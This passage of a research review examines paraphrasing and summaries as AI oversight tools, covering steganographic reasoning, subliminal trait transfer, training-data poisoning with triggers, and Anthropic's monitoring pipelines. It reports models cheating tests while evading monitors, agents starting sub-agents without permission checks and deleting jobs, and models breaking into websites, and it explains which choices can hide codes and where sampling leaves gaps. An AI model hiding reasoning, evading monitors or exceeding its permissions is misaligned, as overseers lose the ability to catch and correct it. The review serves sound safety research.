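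One exception was a task in which the model had to choose which items to pack within a weight limit, and could try several packings before picking the best. Which packings it tried was largely arbitrary, so the choices could carry a hidden calculation without making the answer worse. With examples in the prompt, GPT-5.5 got the hidden result right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer directly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from chance to perfect encoding in about 20 steps of reinforcement learning.

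That run rewarded every correctly hidden value, which ordinary training wouldn't do. When the researchers rewarded only the final result, the same model stayed at chance, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30. The prompt still described the code, so the larger model had to discover that the code was useful but didn't have to invent it.

The researchers changed one value partway through to check whether the successful models used their hidden notes. Beyond the first three or four positions, no model returned to the correct sequence. Most carried the error forward, and the others lost track.

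These results weaken the case for treating hidden messages as an early sign of hidden reasoning, but they are less reassuring about paraphrasing. The formatting that made hidden reasoning hard is a surface signal, which a simple program could often remove. But the packings that a model tried are part of the meaning of its text, so a faithful paraphrase would keep them. Hidden reasoning came most easily in the kind of task where paraphrasing should help least, though the study used only a monitor and did not test paraphrasing.

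*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* recommends that monitors pay special attention to arbitrary choices in agents' work, such as the names of variables in a program. A rewriter could rename variables without affecting what the program does, but couldn't so easily change which files an agent opened first.

The researchers used easy calculations and, in most runs, detailed feedback, so the failures suggest that hidden reasoning is difficult even under favorable conditions. However, they could only prompt the most advanced models, and the models they trained were mostly smaller. Within each method, only the more capable models succeeded on the packing task, so results from 2026 may not hold for the next generation of models.

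The distinction also matters for Kokotajlo's two-model design. The first model only has to hide a message to get a conclusion past the paraphraser, which is easier than hiding its reasoning. It needs to hide its reasoning only if a monitor also reads its original chain of thought. Developers who use this design should therefore monitor the original text as well as the paraphrase.

### Training the paraphraser or the reasoning itself

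In all these designs, the paraphraser stays fixed while the model learns. Anwar and colleagues did the reverse in the earlier coin-flip experiment, training a small paraphraser to translate a model's code words. The coded reasoning raised accuracy by 52 percentage points for the model that wrote it, but by only about 4 for a version trained without the code. Translation nearly eliminated this steganographic gap, and the coded model kept its benefit.

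A paraphraser that translates a model's code into plain language could have an advantage during training over one that destroys the code. Destroying the code lowers the model's score, so training favors codes that survive paraphrasing. If the model can still use the translation, its score stays the same and training no longer favors such codes. It would favor them again as soon as a monitor penalized the model for what the translation revealed.

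The experiment doesn't show whether this would work in practice, because the coded model did not continue training alongside the paraphraser and the task had only two possible answers. Most importantly, Anwar and colleagues had a version of the model that they knew did not use the code. A developer who suspects a real model of using a code may not have such a version. A code this simple also may not require a paraphraser. With a similar code, the gap also shrank when the independent model had more time to think about the text, and that model worked out the code words more often.

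Another option is to train the reasoning model to be more open. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. For a prompt x, reasoning z and output o, the reward is

r = (1/|o|) × [log π(o | x, z) − log(average of π(o | x, zₖ))]

where π is the probability the model gives to the output, |o| is the output's length, and the average is over the reasoning from several attempts at the same prompt. The reward is high when an output fits its own reasoning much better than the reasoning from the other attempts. If the school's agent wrote the same bland note whichever supplier it chose, it would earn almost nothing. A second term penalizes changes in how the model responds to a given piece of reasoning, which makes it costly to invent a new code.

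They tried this on a programming model that they had trained to cheat on tests without alerting a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, while its false alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the second term, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating, but its false alarm rate rose to 20.1%. When they instead rewarded longer reasoning until it reached about the same length, the monitor caught only 3.9%.

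The monitor never contributed to the reward, so the model had no direct incentive to learn to evade it. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating. The second term measures changes from the model's starting point, so it discourages the model from developing new codes but not from using one it already has.

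## Experiments on paraphrased training data

A model can pick up a trait from its training text even when nobody rewards the trait. A developer who distrusts a teacher model could therefore paraphrase its text before training a student model on it. Developers could also paraphrase web text to remove content that someone planted to influence future models.

The paraphraser finishes before training starts, so the writer of the text gets no reward for wording that survives paraphrasing, unlike a model that trains with a paraphraser in place.

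### How a trait passes through unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025. In their main experiment, as Gisler and colleagues summarize it, a teacher model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. Student models trained on those numbers chose owls as their favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did, even though the researchers had filtered out any output that referred to the trait. Teachers trained to behave harmfully also passed on that behavior through numbers.

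Part of the explanation is a theorem by Cloud and colleagues, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) cite in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. The theorem shows that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the output is about.

A simplified version of the argument is short. Let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

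Δ = η JᵀJδ

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η |Jδ|²

which can't be negative. The topic of the text affects J, and so the size of the overlap, but not its sign. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because they then have different matrices.

This leaves a gap, because most experiments give the teacher its trait through a system prompt, a standing instruction that changes no weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for that case. It relies on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push a model toward some behavior. The explanation has four steps:

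1. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in much the same direction on every prompt, as a steering vector would.
2. The shift makes the teacher talk about cats, but it also slightly changes unrelated choices, such as which number comes next. Filtering removes the talk about cats and leaves the other changes.
3. Each piece of training text pushes the student slightly in the direction that would reproduce those choices. The pushes are small but consistent, so they add up.
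4. The student ends up with a similar shift in its own activations. When someone asks for its favorite animal, the shift has its other effect, and the student is more likely to answer "cat".

Blank and colleagues tested this explanation in both the teacher and the student. Removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Reversing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the acquired behavior. The explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. In one model, steering could not produce a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either.

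The shift doesn't explain the whole effect, since adding it to an untrained model did not fully reproduce the trained student's preference. The effect also depends on how developers train the model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model (a method called LoRA) and vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. Students trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service reliably picked up traits, but OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works.

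Other evidence also suggests that traits don't transfer through the meaning of the training data. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, and transfer increased by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. If a trait is carried by patterns that only one model produces and only that model responds to, a paraphrase by a different model should remove it.

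### Paraphrasing prompts, chunks and whole answers

Prasanna and colleagues' October 2026 test of this is the most useful because it measured both the benefits and the unwanted traits that the student gained from the data. Their teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is better at mathematics than their student, Llama-3.3-70B. A system prompt gave the teacher a preference for owls, wolves or elephants. The teacher's answers to general chat requests made up 60% of the training data, and its answers to olympiad mathematics problems made up the other 40%. The researchers dropped any answer that contained the animal's name or one of 20 related words, or that another model flagged.

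The student itself did the paraphrasing, since it was the model the developer trusted. It rewrote the data in one of three ways:

- It paraphrased the chat requests and mathematics problems, and left the teacher's answers alone.
- It paraphrased the answers in chunks of whole paragraphs, each slightly over 1,400 characters.
- It paraphrased each answer in one go.

After training, the researchers asked the student for its favorite animal and gave it new olympiad problems. The results are averages over the three animals.

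| What the student paraphrased | Chose the teacher's animal | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 77% |
| Prompts only | 22% | 78% |
| Answers, in chunks | 11% | 73% |
| Whole answers | 5% | 53% |

Paraphrasing the prompts removed about a third of the preference without reducing the student's improvement in mathematics. It left the teacher's solutions unchanged, and Prasanna and colleagues think those solutions carry the habits of reasoning that make the student better at mathematics. Paraphrasing the solutions overwrites some of those habits along with the preference.

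Much of the damage from paraphrasing whole answers occurred because the student often made long solutions much shorter and dropped steps. Paraphrasing in chunks mostly solved this problem. Moving from chunks to whole answers reduced the preference by another 6 points but lowered accuracy by 20 points, which is a poor trade-off. Some of the extra protection may also have come from lost content rather than new wording.

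Roger and Greenblatt had warned that a weak rewriter could cause such losses. Using the student as the rewriter may also leave it less to learn, good or bad, because its paraphrases are closer to what it would have written anyway. Mixing in answers that the student had written without the teacher also lowered both the preference and the mathematics score.

It is less clear why new prompts help when the answers stay exactly the same. The trait may become tied to the context in which the student learned it. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. With that prompt, 97.9% of its answers about its favorite animal mentioned wolves, compared with 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt. Paraphrasing the prompts might weaken the link between the training data and the questions that would elicit the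 trait.

That would be weaker protection than removing the trait. A developer who tested the wolf-loving model only under Qwen's usual prompt would have concluded that nothing had transferred. Preference tests after paraphrasing should therefore use several system prompts, including the one used in training.

The transfer in this comparison was also unusual because it went from a Qwen teacher to a Llama student. Blank and colleagues' explanation predicts little transfer between such different models. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that liking an animal is a very simple trait, and that the student may partly have learned to mention a word more often, without any real preference. Their results might not hold for a trait as complicated as a hidden aim.

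### When the paraphraser has the trait

Using the student as the paraphraser was safe in one respect, because the student could hardly add a trait it didn't already have. But the biased paraphraser that Gisler and colleagues used did pass on its trait, and their checks show that this is hard to detect.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student and collected 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. The teacher, instructed to love a certain animal, paraphrased each sentence many times. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also removed paraphrases containing words related to the animal, then trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. For comparison, they trained another student on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction.

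| Teacher's favorite animal | Increase over the student of the neutral paraphraser |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (could be chance) |
| Elephant | 2.6 points |
| Wolf | 2.1 points |

The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, dolphins and eagles. Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment for those two with sentences that insulted the animal, such as claims that dolphins are vicious bullies. The student's preference still rose, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. When the neutral copy paraphrased the same insults, the preference did not change significantly, so training on text about the animal does not by itself explain the rise.

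A developer can't catch this transfer by checking paraphrases for accuracy, because the ones in this experiment were accurate. A third model rechecked the accepted paraphrases and rejected only 1% to 2% of them. No person checked them systematically, though, and Gisler and colleagues can't rule out slight differences in meaning. Blank and colleagues found that a steering vector also explains transfer through paraphrased text, which supports the view that the trait was in the wording.

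The paraphraser therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as the text. The transfer from Qwen to Llama suggests that even a paraphraser from an unrelated family isn't completely safe. Using the student as the paraphraser avoids this problem but brings back the loss of quality.

### Planted content from the web

Some developers already rephrase web pages before training to get cleaner prose, so any protection against planted content is a side effect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They placed several kinds of unwanted content in copies of web pages, had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia in pieces of up to 225 words, and checked what unwanted content remained.

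| Planted content | Share of pages on which it survived |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers to questions | 70.0% |
| Fluent claims that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
| A trigger string, placed with the harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Random characters | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of earlier text | 1.0% |

This pattern is expected given the difference between surface and semantic signals, since the paraphraser was not told to judge whether a claim was true.

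A third of the fluent claims disappeared, which is more surprising. An encyclopedic style may leave little room for a remark that one brand is better than another. These figures cover only planted content, so they don't show how many ordinary statements the paraphraser lost. If it lost a third of those too, the rephrased pages would be much worse training data.

The trigger string and the harmful answers were on the same pages. An attacker who plants both wants a model that behaves normally until a user enters the trigger. On most pages, paraphrasing removed the trigger but kept the harmful answer, so a model could no longer learn to connect the two from those pages. It could still learn to give harmful answers in general, which would be less useful to the attacker and easier for the developer to notice.

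With a survival rate of 6.7%, an attack is still possible but requires more pages. Graf and colleagues cite research in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a triggered behavior, regardless of the size of the model or its training data. If each page survived or failed independently, an attacker would need about 3,700 pages to get 250 triggers past the paraphraser. For the two kinds of surface pattern, the attacker would need more than 20,000.

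Claims that survive paraphrasing can affect a model. Graf and colleagues trained small models from scratch on unparaphrased data in which 0.1% of the text consisted of claims favoring one company over a rival. The largest model preferred the favored company's name in 71.5% of new comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without the claims. Further training as a chat assistant shrank the difference to less than 3 points, a larger reduction than paraphrasing would have achieved for this kind of content.

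### Why studies of paraphrasing disagree

Schrodi and colleagues reported in 2025 that paraphrasing suppressed subliminal learning. By contrast, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that a planted preference survived in general chat data even when another model paraphrased every answer and the student and teacher came from different model families. Several differences in design could explain the conflict.

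The most basic difference is that the two studies paraphrased different halves of the data. According to Prasanna and colleagues, the earlier study, by Schrodi and colleagues, paraphrased the prompts, and the teacher's answers were sequences of numbers. This changed the setting in which the student learned but not the text that carried the trait. Success with prompts therefore gives little reason to expect success with answers, or the reverse.

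Studies that paraphrase prompts differ in how much they rewrite. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained five small models on a biased teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems. They replaced only the instruction about how to lay out the answer, choosing from 5,184 versions, and kept the problem and the solution. Students still picked up the teacher's bias in many cases. Prasanna and colleagues paraphrased the problems themselves and got a partial reduction in transmission. The weaker result from changing only the layout instruction is not surprising, because most of the original context stayed the same.

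The kind of text probably matters more. A number sequence has almost no meaning that could relate to owls, so the trait has to pass through patterns specific to one model. In general chat, a teacher has many choices about what to say, and some may reflect its preference. Gisler and colleagues point out that associations with the trait remained after filtering in earlier work on transfer through chat data. A faithful paraphrase would keep such associations.

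The effect of paraphrasing may also depend on how the teacher and student are related. If a trait passes between two unrelated models, both must respond to the same features of the text. A third model that paraphrases the text may respond to those features too, and so preserve them. A trait that passes only between copies of one model is more likely to depend on details that an unrelated paraphraser would never reproduce. If so, paraphrasing works best against transfer that a developer can also avoid by choosing a student from another model family.

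The October 2026 comparison doesn't fully fit this account. It also used chat data and unrelated models, yet paraphrasing whole answers cut the preference from 34% to 5%. The paraphraser shortened many answers, so it may have dropped the meaningful associations as well. The chunked paraphrases lost less content and left more of the preference in place.

Some of the disagreement could also come from how studies measure the effect. Yanagisawa and colleagues tracked the probability of each animal's name throughout training and found sudden rises and reversals that a single test at the end would miss. Some animals became more or less likely even when the teacher had no bias. Studies that test at different points in training, or without a neutral teacher for comparison, could therefore reach different conclusions from similar data.

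Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle the question. In it, a single biased teacher model would write both numbers and chat answers, and researchers would paraphrase the prompts, the answers or both. They would then train two student models on each version, one from the teacher's family and one from another.

### Defenses that leave the text alone

Prasanna and colleagues found that repeating examples worked better than any of their paraphrases. When they trained the student on 1,000 examples repeated 16 times instead of 16,000 examples seen once, the preference fell from 34% to 2%, and the student kept its gains in mathematics. They suspect that the student memorized particular wordings and so had less need to learn the faint pattern behind them, but they don't know whether repetition would work for more complex traits.

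Another option is to penalize the student for departing from its original predictions. Yanagisawa and colleagues did this strongly during the first pass through the data and less and less after that. On the mathematics data, the average rise in the probability of the teacher's animal fell from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9. The average gain in mathematics accuracy fell only slightly, from 23.0 points to 22.2, although one of the five models lost 7 points. The method worked more consistently than paraphrasing the layout instructions, but the researchers did not compare it with paraphrasing the answers.

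Some defenses require the developer to know which trait to look for. For example, naming the unwanted trait in the student's training prompt worked for Prasanna and colleagues only when the prompt was specific. Egan and colleagues argue that all existing defenses have this requirement, but paraphrasing, repeating examples and the penalty do not. Their own method identifies the trait from changes in the student's weights. The teacher writes several datasets on different subjects, and the developer trains a separate copy of the student on each. The copies learn different skills, but the trait should change their weights in nearly the same way. The developer can estimate that common change, exaggerate it to see what the trait is, and then remove it. In tests with animal preferences, this suppressed the trait with almost no effect on the student's other work.

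Developers should sometimes want the trait to pass from teacher to student. Prasanna and colleagues took 14 models that other researchers had trained to have a secret habit and deny it. Under the most direct questioning, these models admitted the habit 22% of the time on average. Students trained on their ordinary chat answers admitted it 65% of the time, measured at the point in training when each student admitted it most often. The students had apparently learned the habit more readily than the concealment. The method worked well only when teacher and student shared a base model.

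Paraphrasing the answers would probably weaken that evidence, for the same reason it protects a student. A developer who distrusts a teacher model could train one student on the original text and question it about the teacher, then train another on the paraphrased text and deploy that one.

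## Reports from systems in which summaries are used for oversight

Anthropic uses summaries to oversee the people who use its models and the AI agents working inside the company. Its reports on these systems cover real traffic rather than planted messages, so they can show whether the method is feasible, what it costs and what it has caught. They provide much less evidence about what it has missed, because nobody knows how many harmful cases the traffic contained.

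### Summarizing interactions, then summarizing the summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer. The company expected misuse such as spam and fraud, but thought other kinds might become apparent only after the release. AI companies usually monitor for misuse with classifiers, which score each interaction for particular harms. Sumers and colleagues point out that a classifier evaluates one interaction at a time for harms its developers already know about. Having people read everything the classifiers did not flag would be impractical and raise privacy concerns.

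Their alternative, hierarchical summarization, has four steps:

1. A model reads one complete interaction, including any images, and writes a structured summary of what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a usage report. The report breaks down what the user was doing, discusses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
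3. The model also assigns a harm level, based on definitions and examples in its instructions.
4. A person reads the reports that look worrying. If the person agrees that there may be a violation, they read the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts.

The usage report is possible only because the summaries are short. If a user has 300 interactions of 200,000 tokens each, the full record is 60 million tokens, far more than the model can read at once. The summaries total only 90,000 tokens if each is 300 tokens long. The random sample in the last step also matters because a model that has misjudged a user will probably cite the interactions that support its mistake.

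The instructions list known harms, but the model must also flag anything else that is overtly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the instructions for computer use had not explicitly covered. This is encouraging, but a harm that nobody has recognized yet would be a harder test, because any capable model can already identify explosives as dangerous.

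### Why click fraud needs many interactions

A click farm's requests look much like those of someone testing a website. Suppose one user in a thousand runs a click farm, and such a user is 1.1 times as likely as anyone else to make a given request to click a button. After one request, the probability that the user runs a click farm is still about 0.1%. If each request adds independent evidence, 100 of them multiply the odds by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, and the probability rises to 93%.

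Requests from one user tend to resemble each other, so in practice each adds less evidence than this. But a usage report can also reveal patterns that no single request shows, for instance that the user clicked on hundreds of advertisements and never asked whether a page worked. The individual summaries have to keep the details that reveal such patterns. If each summary recorded only that Claude had clicked a button, the model writing the usage report could not find them.

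Members of Anthropic's safeguards team tested the individual summaries by comparing them with the original interactions, which came from real use and internal tests. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. Both figures count answers of "Mostly" as well as "Yes", so they include summaries with minor faults.

When 2% of summaries are seriously incomplete, oversight can still catch a click farm, which leaves traces in hundreds of interactions, but it is more likely to miss an attempt to buy explosives, which might appear in only one.

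Sumers and colleagues found usage reports harder to assess because they contain more abstract conclusions. Reviewers considered the reports highly reliable, and the team checked the harm levels against the reviewers' judgments. However, the reviewers read the underlying prompts only when a report looked worrying. This procedure is good at exposing false alarms, but it could easily miss a harmful user whose report looked innocent.

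Excluding activity by known testers, the worst behavior the system found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. There may have been little serious misuse, and Claude did regularly refuse harmful requests, but the summaries could also have missed the worst cases.

### Clio and its privacy protections

Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across many users, whereas hierarchical summarization examines individual users. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) wanted to learn how people use Claude without anyone reading the conversations. A model describes each conversation, for example by stating the task the user wanted done. A program groups similar descriptions, and a model then gives each group a title and a summary. Analysts see the groups, arranged from broad categories to narrow ones.

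Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

1. The model that describes each conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
2. The system discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
3. The model that summarizes each group has the same instruction to omit private information.
4. Another model reads the group summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

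Clio's output is free text, so Tamkin and colleagues could not easily give a mathematical guarantee of privacy and tested the system instead. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final groups. They counted information as private if it could identify even a small group of people, such as a village of 100 or a business with 15 employees.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio can identify what conversations are about, which is easier than telling whether a user has harmful intentions. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

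Clio has also revealed misuse that was not apparent from individual conversations. In one case, many accounts were used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to abuse the service, and removed them. Clio could group conversations by meaning, so it found several such schemes that simple text matching would have missed because the wording varied.

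Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group with how often the classifiers flagged it. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but some of the disagreements showed that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and that they wrongly flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, so the comparison could not reveal harm that both the model and the classifiers missed.

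### When protecting privacy removes evidence

Suppose a man asks Claude for help in 40 conversations, each about the daily movements of the same woman. Her name is private information, but it also connects the conversations. If the summaries leave it out, they may describe only general questions about bus times, gyms and opening hours. Clio might also discard the group because all the conversations came from one account.

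For this reason, Anthropic turns off two of Clio's privacy layers in safety investigations, the minimum group size and the final check for private information. The small number of staff with access can also trace the results back to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a help page for users, describes automatic anonymization for research and for studies of overall usage, where removing evidence matters least.

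Even with these changes, Clio finds only patterns that recur across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a harmful pattern is absent.

Hierarchical summarization protects privacy differently. The summaries may contain sensitive details, but Anthropic restricts access to them as it does to the original text. This preserves evidence but also gives some employees access to it. Those employees still read less private text, because the summaries let them go straight to the interactions that seem relevant.

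The conflict also affects how long a company keeps the originals. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's report, says Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Attacks on computer systems and attempts to develop biological weapons may consist of requests that each look harmless. Anthropic has also seen attackers use a customer's stolen account against that customer, and it caught several of them only by looking across many requests.

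Customers whose agreements prevent Anthropic from keeping their data would lose some privacy. Anthropic could keep only summaries and delete the original text, but then a reviewer couldn't check whether a summary was right.

### Monitoring Anthropic's own coding agents

Anthropic also monitors its employees' use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Here the main concern is that the agent itself might do something harmful, such as sabotaging safety research. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a process with four stages:

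1. For more than 90% of employees, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.5 checks at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. It also reads the earlier actions in the same session. The monitor raises about 10,000 flags a week.
2. A classifier based on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 removes common kinds of false alarm.
3. A tool based on the same smaller model summarizes the remaining transcripts, then summarizes the summaries.
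4. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

If a person needed five minutes for each flagged transcript, reading 10,000 of them would take 833 hours, or a week's work for about 21 people. Reading 20 would take less than two hours, but a person would then read the full text of only about one flagged transcript in 500, and oversight of the rest would depend on the filter and the summaries.

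Anthropic tested only the monitor that raises the flags. It caught 91% of 187 simulated subtle attacks and about 87 of the 88 cases in three smaller sets. These results do not measure how many real attacks would have reached the researcher, since the filter or the summaries could have left some out. In actual use, neither the monitor nor employees found any action that would have contributed significantly to the kinds of sabotage Anthropic was looking for.

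Privacy also limits this system. Most of the employees it did not cover had opted out, some because they used Claude Code on customers' data, which the monitor could not yet protect adequately.

### What changed in later reports

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April alongside the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a larger system and the first test of its later stages. One monitor now read the agents' responses, including their reasoning, and another also read the prompts.

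| | Report on Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of actions in common coding tools | At least 10% | 25%, plus a separate check of all responses with reasoning |
| Share of flags removed by the filter | Not given | 95% for the monitor that reads prompts |
| Full transcripts a person reads per week | About 20 | About 50 |
| Test of the filter and summaries | None | 4 of 5 planted transcripts reached a researcher |

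If the system samples each action independently with a 25% probability, it has a 99.7% chance of picking at least one action from a session of 20. It sampled only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools, so the chance for a session of the same length was about 4%.

To test its monitoring, Anthropic put five transcripts from an internal exercise into one day's traffic. The monitor flagged all five, and four made it through the filter and the summaries. With so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic also regularly changed the filters without measuring how this affected detection.

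In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of other jobs on Anthropic's computers. The monitor flagged both, but the later stages did not pass either one on to a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was because those stages focused on the most dangerous kinds of behavior, though it would have liked to see these incidents too. As with the school's spending summary, a summary made for one purpose left out something that mattered for another.

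The system alerted researchers to several of the most important dangerous actions and to several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. It is therefore useful in practice, though its detection rate is unknown. An evaluator from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

By August, the sampling rates were much the same. According to ai.rud.is, the security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misaligned models all occurred in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. Better summaries would not have helped with transcripts that the monitor never processed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents.

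### Summaries of reasoning shown to users

AI companies also show users summaries in place of a model's chain of thought. A forum discussion, *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, quotes two statements from Anthropic about its Claude 4 models. According to the system card, a smaller model summarized only the longest reasoning, about 5% of cases, and users saw the rest in full. The developer documentation described summaries as the normal output and gave "preventing misuse" as a reason for them.

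Participants disagreed about how often Anthropic summarized the reasoning of later models, since the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 no longer included the 5% figure. They had no such doubt about OpenAI and Google, whose models showed summaries. Even a 5% rate could matter for oversight, because the longest reasoning is probably the hardest to check without a summary.

One misuse of Claude's reasoning is distillation by competitors, who can train their own models on it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that the resulting models would lack safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to make copying harder.

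With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic extended this defense to the remarks an agent writes between its actions. According to ai.rud.is, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 shortens and paraphrases remarks of 50 to 500 tokens. Anthropic trained other models on real transcripts to measure the effect. The summaries clearly reduced how much those models improved at programming and cyberattacks, but results in biology were mixed. The loss of skill in a student model is intended here, whereas it was an unwanted side effect in the experiments on paraphrased training data. Anthropic does not yet consider the defenses highly robust against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

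The original text remains available inside the system. locoremind's *Security Deep Dive* quotes a comment in Anthropic's code saying that the server can restore the original remarks in later turns, as it does with reasoning. If so, the model continues from its own words, and the summary does not disrupt a hidden code in them. Anthropic's internal monitors also read the agents' full reasoning, according to the company's April update. Users, customers and outside researchers lose access to the original text.

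There is little evidence on how closely these summaries match the originals. Anthropic's distillation tests measured how much summarizing hinders imitators who train models on the output, but not how much information readers lose. Preventing distillation conflicts with supporting oversight, because a summary that preserved every useful step would help overseers but would also be good training data.

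None of these accounts includes a comparison like the one Sumers and colleagues made, in which people read summaries alongside the originals. The forum discussion contains only anecdotes. One participant recalled a summarizer that refused to summarize sexual role-play, and another mentioned that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes reasoned in strange phrases. A fluent summary could hide such phrases from a user.

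An action omitted from the summary remains in the agent's record, so users should treat the summary as a convenient guide to what the agent was doing and rely on the record when something important is at stake.

### Cases that monitoring missed

Several of the failures that Anthropic has disclosed were discovered in other ways. In one case, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent started other agents without the usual permission checks. People noticed when one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

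In another case, a setting turned off both the blocking of dangerous biology requests and the record of which requests the classifiers had flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months and that about 50,000 contractors had this access. Anthropic still had raw transcripts, so it later searched them with another model and found no concerning misuse. It could not have done this search if it had kept only the record of flagged requests.

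These gaps affect how much reassurance a clean record gives. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, observes that many of Anthropic's arguments treat the absence of detected cases as evidence that there were none. These arguments depend on the claim that current models probably cannot hide harmful plans and actions from oversight.

Finding no incidents is good evidence that none occurred if the monitor would probably have detected one. If a monitor would detect a certain kind of incident 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the odds that one occurred by 80%. The odds fall by only 4% if the monitor would detect the incident 4% of the time, for example because it samples few of an agent's actions.

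Anthropic's search for past security incidents shows how hard it is to be sure that every incident has been found. In some tests, its models had unintended internet access and broke into real websites. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic noticed three such incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted a review of old transcripts. The review covered 141,006 test runs. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been only three.

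Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while preparing material for METR, among transcripts that the review had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others. That is better evidence than the original review, but a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time.

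## Detection tests that compare summaries with full transcripts

Summaries let Anthropic oversee more activity than people could read, but its reports don't settle whether a monitor catches more harm from a summary or from the whole record. Researchers can test this on records they already know to be harmful or harmless.

Summaries could make detection easier or harder. A long record consists mostly of routine steps, so a monitor may overlook the one that matters or fail to connect two that are far apart. Someone checking 500 entries in the school agent's log might skim past the sentence about the outside folder, and a good summary would make that sentence easier to notice. But the summarizer has to judge what matters first, and the monitor can't recover anything the summarizer left out.

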